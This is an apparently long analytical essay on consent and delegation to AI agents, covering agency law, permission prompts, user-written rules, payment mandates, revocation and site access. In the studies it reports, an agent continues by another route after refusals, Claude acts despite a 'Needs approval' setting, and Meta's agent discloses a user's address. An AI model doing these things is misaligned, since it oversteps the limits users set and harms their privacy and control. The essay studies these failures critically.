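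Nina shouldn't be able to stop Ruth from giving her own score to a doctor or writing about her own illness, even though both reveal something about Nina. Most of what people say about their lives reveals something about their relatives, and a family or community that could forbid it could also stop a woman from reporting abuse. A group's leaders don't always protect its weaker members. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court declined to let a woman challenge her tribe's membership rule in federal court. The rule excluded her children because their father was an outsider, but admitted the children of men who married outsiders.

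The case for a veto is much stronger when a company wants to buy thousands of scores to set insurance prices. Ruth would lose only a small payment if she couldn't sell, while much of the harm from a sale would fall on other people. A community could reasonably restrict bulk sales of data while leaving its members free to speak, seek treatment and publish. A Māori speaker could still record an audiobook for an American publisher, but the publisher would need further permission to train a model of te reo on the recording.

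### Whether ordinary regulation would do better

A legislature can already restrict harmful uses of data, and unlike an assembly it can bind companies and answer to voters. A law against detaining people solely because of a tattoo would protect Ben without a vote on Adam's photos. Acemoglu and colleagues consider taxes on data sales. In theory, a tax set separately for each person could produce the best outcome, but they call it impractical, and a uniform tax helps only under some conditions. They also propose that an intermediary remove what people's data reveals about others before a company receives it. In their model, competition between companies doesn't solve the problem.

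The law could also give a right to the person the data affects. In *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026), a firm that shares one customer's data changes the prices another seller charges similar customers, raising some and lowering others. Sun finds that letting each customer veto the use of that data in setting her own price works better than banning the sharing or allowing all of it. Nina could then stop an insurer from using Ruth's score against her, and Ruth could still share it. This result weakens Viljoen's claim that individual rights can't deal with such effects. But it comes from a model of pricing, and in practice Nina would have to find out that the insurer had used her sister's data.

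For most national questions, an assembly seems more useful for advising lawmakers than for replacing them. It can spend days on a question that a parliament would settle in an afternoon, and a government that rejects its advice can be required to explain why.

Māori have reason not to rely on ordinary law alone, because they are a minority of New Zealand's voters and an ordinary law passed in 1867 drove te reo out of schools. Tribal control over recordings gives them some protection from a future majority that tries to decide for them. They still need Parliament's help against companies that never accepted Te Hiku's licence, because an agreement among Māori cannot bind a company like OpenAI.

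## People who let AI agents act for them

A person who lets an AI agent act for her agrees to decisions that nobody has made yet. Suppose Elena is planning a weekend in Denver and tells an agent to "book my trip for under 900 dollars". The agent will choose a flight and a hotel, pay with her card and accept the sellers' terms in her name. Unlike a voice actor who can read the contract before licensing a replica, Elena can't read the hotel's terms before she gives the instruction, because the agent hasn't found the hotel yet.

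### What the law expects of a human agent

People delegated decisions to each other long before software could act for them. Agency law governs these arrangements, in which one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under her control. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The rules are easiest to follow through an example in which Elena hires a human travel agent.

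He has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes Elena wants, based on what she has told him. This includes steps she didn't mention but the booking needs, such as giving the airline her date of birth. He can buy a $640 flight and a $220 hotel stay, but he can't spend $950 or send her to Las Vegas because it's cheaper. Whether he can buy a $12 insurance policy is less clear. It fits the budget, but she didn't ask for it, so his authority depends on whether he has reason to think she would want it.

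If the travel agent spends $950 anyway, Elena can ratify the booking, and the law then treats it as though she had authorised it from the start. She could do this by telling him it's fine, or by knowingly taking the trip. Her approval doesn't bind her if she didn't know an important fact, such as that the hotel is thirty miles from Denver. She can adopt the booking as her own because the agent was acting for her. The writers who took money from Anthropic couldn't ratify its copying in this way, because Anthropic had copied their books for itself.

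Elena can revoke his authority at any time, even if she promised not to, but breaking the promise may cost her money. The revocation takes effect when he learns of it. It doesn't cancel a flight he has already bought, and a hotel that reasonably believes he still works for her may be able to hold her to a booking he makes afterward.

He also owes Elena loyalty. If two similar hotels cost $220 and $260, he can't pick the more expensive one because it pays him a commission, unless she knows about it and agrees. The $900 she gave him is a limit, so he shouldn't aim to spend all of it.

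A one-time permission, such as a patient's consent to an operation, covers a particular act. Elena instead gives her agent the power to make choices for her and to bind her to agreements with strangers, and he owes her duties for as long as he holds that power. Her instruction can be much vaguer than a good persona licence because his duty of loyalty covers choices she didn't foresee.

The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent can't owe Elena any duties. The rules on scope are still a sensible test of what she agreed to, but some person or company has to owe her a duty of loyalty. The obvious candidate is the company that runs the agent, since it decides whether hotels can pay for a higher place in the results. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, want agents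 to operate under duties of this kind. They add that an agent that gathers training data for its maker while working for a user has gone beyond what the user delegated. Unless the law or a contract puts such a duty on the company, Elena is trusting it to act loyally without being obliged to.

### How people handle permission prompts

Making an agent ask before every step seems to be the most cautious way to delegate. Programmers have tried this for longer than travellers, because coding agents routinely ask permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented.

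The company published these figures to argue for replacing most prompts with automated review, in which another AI model checks each action. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness because most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them. Someone who rejects a plan may only want a better one, just as Elena might turn down a 6 a.m. flight without seeing anything wrong with it. Still, she has to read the plan to know the flight is in it.

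Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline during a session looks like fatigue, but some of it could be because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so may have made up more of the late group. Even so, a company that knew these numbers could hardly treat the fiftieth click as good evidence that a user had agreed to something dangerous.

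Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These volunteers were describing their own habits, and Anthropic's test suggests that they overstate their care. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

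Three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Designers therefore seem able to save people's attention for the requests that matter. Elena is more likely to notice a question about her passport number if the agent hasn't already asked permission to open eleven airline websites.

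Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect only tiredness or a deadline. If Elena approves three seat upgrades on a busy afternoon, a system that learns from her clicks might start buying upgrades without asking, even though she never decided to give it standing permission.

Their interviews also show two ways an agent can stay within its permissions and still disappoint its user. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by a different route. He couldn't tell whether that route respected the limits he had meant to set. If Elena refuses to let an agent book a flight with her credit card, it might use her airline credit instead. That would help if she was only worried about the card,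 but it would infuriate her if she didn't want the flight. The researchers suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Even a clear setting may not do what the user expects. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a University of Washington study, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended to offer either constant prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. When the researchers chose "Needs approval" for an email account connected to the Claude chatbot, Claude still created a draft without asking. It explained that it had inferred permission from their request. Creating a draft does little harm, and a human assistant might well have made the same inference. But a user who has chosen "Needs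 approval" has said how she wants to give permission, so the product shouldn't infer it from her request.

### Rules that users write themselves

If people tire of prompts, they could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks it had been given. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions to help with the trip budget, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

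One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an AI reviewer that allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. A third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How participants gave permission | Prompts per person | Share of excessive actions blocked |
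|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 60% |
| Automated review, then the participant | 10 | 54% |
| Their own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action. It was also about 14 points lower than with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

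Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide later, when prompted. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, while people in the group that was asked about every action approved only 40% of the same actions. The experiment can't explain the difference, but perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already taken care of safety. For private data, "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary one, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

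This was an 11-minute simulation with no real money at stake, and a late round of recruitment added people only to the group that wrote rules. Excluding them gave a similar result but left just 16 people in that group. The study also counts anything outside the assigned tasks as excessive. Someone who approved the lounge pass may have wanted one. If so, the prompt worked and she gave the agent new authority. The results are therefore better evidence about how people use "ask" than about how often agents act against their wishes.

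### An action, a plan or a limit

Elena could consent to her trip in any of three ways.

| | What she approves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Opening a site, sending her date of birth, paying $640 | She can stop any single step | She may stop reading long before the payment |
| A plan | A Friday flight and two nights at a named hotel for $860, refundable until Thursday | She sees the choices that matter together | A price may change after she approves |
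| A standing rule | Up to $900 in total, one flight and one hotel, no passport details without asking | The agent can work while she sleeps | She can't foresee every case |

Approving each action gives her the most control in theory, but she sees only one part of the trip at a time. A payment of $640 looks reasonable until she learns that the only hotels left cost $400. A plan shows her both prices before she spends anything, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. That rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan, because Anthropic's test put the dangerous command in a single prompt rather than in a plan.

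Standing rules, which users approve in advance, become more attractive as agents multiply. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites, predicts that users will face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex. It describes systems in which a user approves a general aim, such as booking travel for a conference, and software turns it into specific permissions. The software could interpret "under 900 dollars" as a limit on the whole trip or on each payment, and the user would have approved the sentence without seeing which interpretation it had chosen. The system could avoid this by showing the user the permissions in plain words before it starts.

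Signed payment mandates are one way to enforce a spending limit. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses these mandates, in September 2025 with support from more than 60 organisations. A mandate is a digital record of what a user has authorised, with a cryptographic signature that lets others check that it came from her and that nobody has altered it. If Elena is present, she signs the exact basket and price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs her conditions in advance, such as the most it can spend. A seller or payment company that checks the mandate can refuse a $950 charge that exceeds her limit, even if the agent has concluded that she would want the purchase.

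A mandate would also help in a dispute, because Elena and her bank would no longer have to argue about what she had told a chatbot. But it would prove only what she signed, not that she understood the conditions. Its spending limit also wouldn't stop the agent from acting against her interests. An $890 trip could fall within the limit even if the agent had ignored an identical one for $700 because the more expensive hotel paid the agent's maker.

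For a trip like Elena's, the best arrangement seems to be an approved plan with a firm spending limit. The agent searches freely, shows her one plan, and books it without further questions unless the plan changes. If the flight goes up by $15 and the total is still under $900, it can buy the ticket. If the hotel is full, the agent should ask her again, because a different hotel is a different plan. For longer tasks, it could check in partway through. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake can mean starting again.

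### When an agent accepts terms or shares data

The agent has to accept the hotel's terms to book a room. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which software can form a contract for its user even if no human reviewed the terms. Elena is therefore probably bound by ordinary conditions, such as a fee for cancelling late. It also seems fair to say that she agreed to them, because she asked for a hotel room and knows that hotels have cancellation rules.

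Suppose the booking page also offers a loyalty scheme that shares guests' details with "marketing partners". The booking doesn't require it, so the agent has no authority to join and should leave the box unticked. The case is harder if the hotel won't take the booking unless guests install an app that reads their contacts. Accepting would be necessary for this booking, but few travellers would expect it, and Elena could stay somewhere else. The agent should ask her or choose another hotel. If it accepts anyway, the hotel would have a weak claim that she consented, since it knew how unusual the demand was and could have asked her directly.

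Agents could improve consent to terms. Elena would probably have skipped the terms, as most people do, but an agent can read forty pages in seconds and warn her about one bad clause. But agency law generally treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows about the task. If courts applied that rule to software, Elena could be treated as knowing about a clause that the agent processed and never mentioned. It would be fairer to hold her to surprising terms only if the agent pointed them out to her.

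Sharing data is harder to undo than overspending. Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's agent, Muse, gave out a user's home address without his permission and sent a buyer to his house. Sellers often have to give buyers an address eventually, so the disclosure may have looked like a normal part of the task. Elena could get a refund for a room she didn't want, but she couldn't take back her address once a stranger had it. She could ratify the disclosure afterwards, but refusing to ratify it wouldn't undo it. It therefore makes sense for agents to ask before they disclose an address or a passport number for the first time, even if they handle small payments without asking.

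### When revocation stops at the first agent

At ten o'clock Elena learns that Marcus is ill, and she tells her agent to stop. The agent has already passed the hotel search to another company's specialist agent, which books a room at five past ten. Jenkins and colleagues foresaw this kind of failure, and South explains why it is hard to prevent. Elena's agent gives the second agent a digital credential that proves its authority to act. Some types of credential let an agent make a more limited copy for the next agent without contacting the issuer. The hotel can check that the copy is genuine without checking whether Elena's permission still stands. This makes delegation fast, but there may be no central place where she can cancel all the permissions.

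South calls the problem largely unsolved. One partial remedy is a shared signalling system through which companies tell each other when a user has withdrawn access. Another is to limit how many times each credential can be used. If the hotel agent can make only one booking, for at most $260, Elena can lose no more than the price of that room, even if companies are slow to learn that she has withdrawn access. Neither remedy recovers personal details that the second agent has already given to several hotels.

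The hotel did nothing wrong, because it could not have known that Elena had changed her mind. But making her pay would be harsh, since she may not have known that a second agent existed. The company that runs her agent is best placed to bear the cost, because it chose to pass on her authority and could have kept a way to withdraw it.

Users may be unable to revoke an agent's permission even when only one company is involved. When Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way to revoke that access within the app. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, a user had to change the computer's settings, where possible, or uninstall the app. Researchers have also put more effort into how users grant permission than into how they revoke it. Of the 21 proposed systems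 Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those only between sessions.

### Marcus, who never agreed

To choose the dates, the agent reads Elena's messages from Marcus, one of which also describes his divorce. Elena may read what her friend sent her, and people have long let secretaries open their letters, so it would be strange if she needed Marcus's permission to have software find a date in a message. But a secretary doesn't normally keep a copy for her employment agency, and Elena can't consent for Marcus to the agent's maker storing his news or training a model on it. Zhang and Xu make a similar point about a dispute in China between the messaging service WeChat and the AI agent Doubao. In that dispute, an agent inside one person's account handles messages from people who never delegated anything.

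They also note that people may no longer know whether a person wrote the messages they receive. If Elena's agent texts Marcus that she lands at six, he loses nothing. If it then asks how he has been since the divorce, he may confide in software, believing he is talking to a friend. Elena can't consent to that deception for him, but labelling the agent's messages would solve most of the problem.

An agent can also affect other people in ways that don't involve personal data. Elena's agent might reserve refundable rooms at eight Denver hotels while it compares prices, then cancel seven the night before. She gets a good deal, but seven hotels lose business and other travellers can't find a room. Her permission doesn't make this acceptable, because she can't authorise an agent to do what she couldn't decently do herself.

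### Whether a site can refuse her agent

So far the sites have let Elena's agent in, though many of their operators would rather keep it out. Pattison and colleagues argue that someone who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent, and that there should be a strong presumption against blocking it. They say this gives the agent no new right of its own. When a surrogate makes medical decisions for a patient who can't speak, a doctor who ignores the surrogate ignores the patient's own authority. Similarly, a site that blocks Elena's agent interferes with something she was free to do. A site can't reasonably insist that she use a particular browser, and an agent is another way of reaching the same page.

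An obvious objection is that services often forbid people to share access, as when a newspaper forbids Elena to lend her subscription to Marcus. Pattison and colleagues answer that Marcus might otherwise have bought his own subscription, whereas the agent would not have. That is persuasive as long as the agent works only for Elena. If its maker also keeps the articles, another party is using her subscription without the newspaper's permission, and on Pattison and colleagues' view, Elena's delegation does not cover this use.

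Companies have other reasons to refuse agents access to their sites. Some told Pattison and colleagues that one request through an agent can cause twenty times the traffic of a human visit. Agents also don't look at the advertisements that pay for free pages, and companies say they own their servers and have no general duty to help a rival. The researchers would allow restrictions that respond to a real harm in the least restrictive way, such as a limit on how fast an agent can load pages. They are less sympathetic about advertising, since people may already use ad blockers, but the companies' case here is stronger than they allow. If everyone sent agents to read free hotel reviews, nobody would pay for the reviews, and there would soon be none for Elena's agent to read. Charging agents a small fee would address this better than banning them.

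The argument has already reached an American appeals court. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for its user. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon alleged that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse, put privacy at risk and forced it to filter out agent traffic before charging advertisers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising and upselling.

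In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the appeals court reversed the order on 4 August. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access, because the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) adds that the judges thought a ban would reduce consumer choice. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continues in the lower court.

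Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The judges relied partly on the fact that Comet routes what it accesses through the user's own device, so they might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers. The ruling doesn't give Elena a general right to delegate, since it interprets laws written to stop people breaking into computers. And if her agent is only a tool, nobody owes her a duty of loyalty under the law of agency.

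A user's consent can settle whether an agent wrongs her, but not whether it wrongs the site it visits. A dinner guest can bring his glasses but can't send his brother in his place, because the host invited him in particular. A hotel's booking page is open to anyone who can pay, so it hardly matters to the hotel who fills in the form. But an online support group for bereaved parents invites the parents themselves, and a member who sent an agent to take part for her would be abusing the invitation. Pattison and colleagues accept that some places online can keep agents out for this reason. A user can therefore delegate much, but not all, of her access.

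Zhang and Xu propose a compromise for the large area in between. If sites can exclude any agent they like, they can wait until users and developers have invested in a useful one and then demand a share of its value. But if users can send any agent they like, its developer has too little reason to prevent harm to the site or to other people. Zhang and Xu would therefore protect only certified agents from exclusion. To be certified, an agent would have to show that the user authorised it and can revoke that authority, that others can audit what it did, and that it collects no more data than the task needs. Their case rests on an economic model with illustrative numbers, and much would depend on who certified the agents, since a scheme that Amazon controlled could exclude rivals as effectively as a ban. But Elena would want to know most of the same things before giving an agent her card that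 the agent would have to prove to the hotel.
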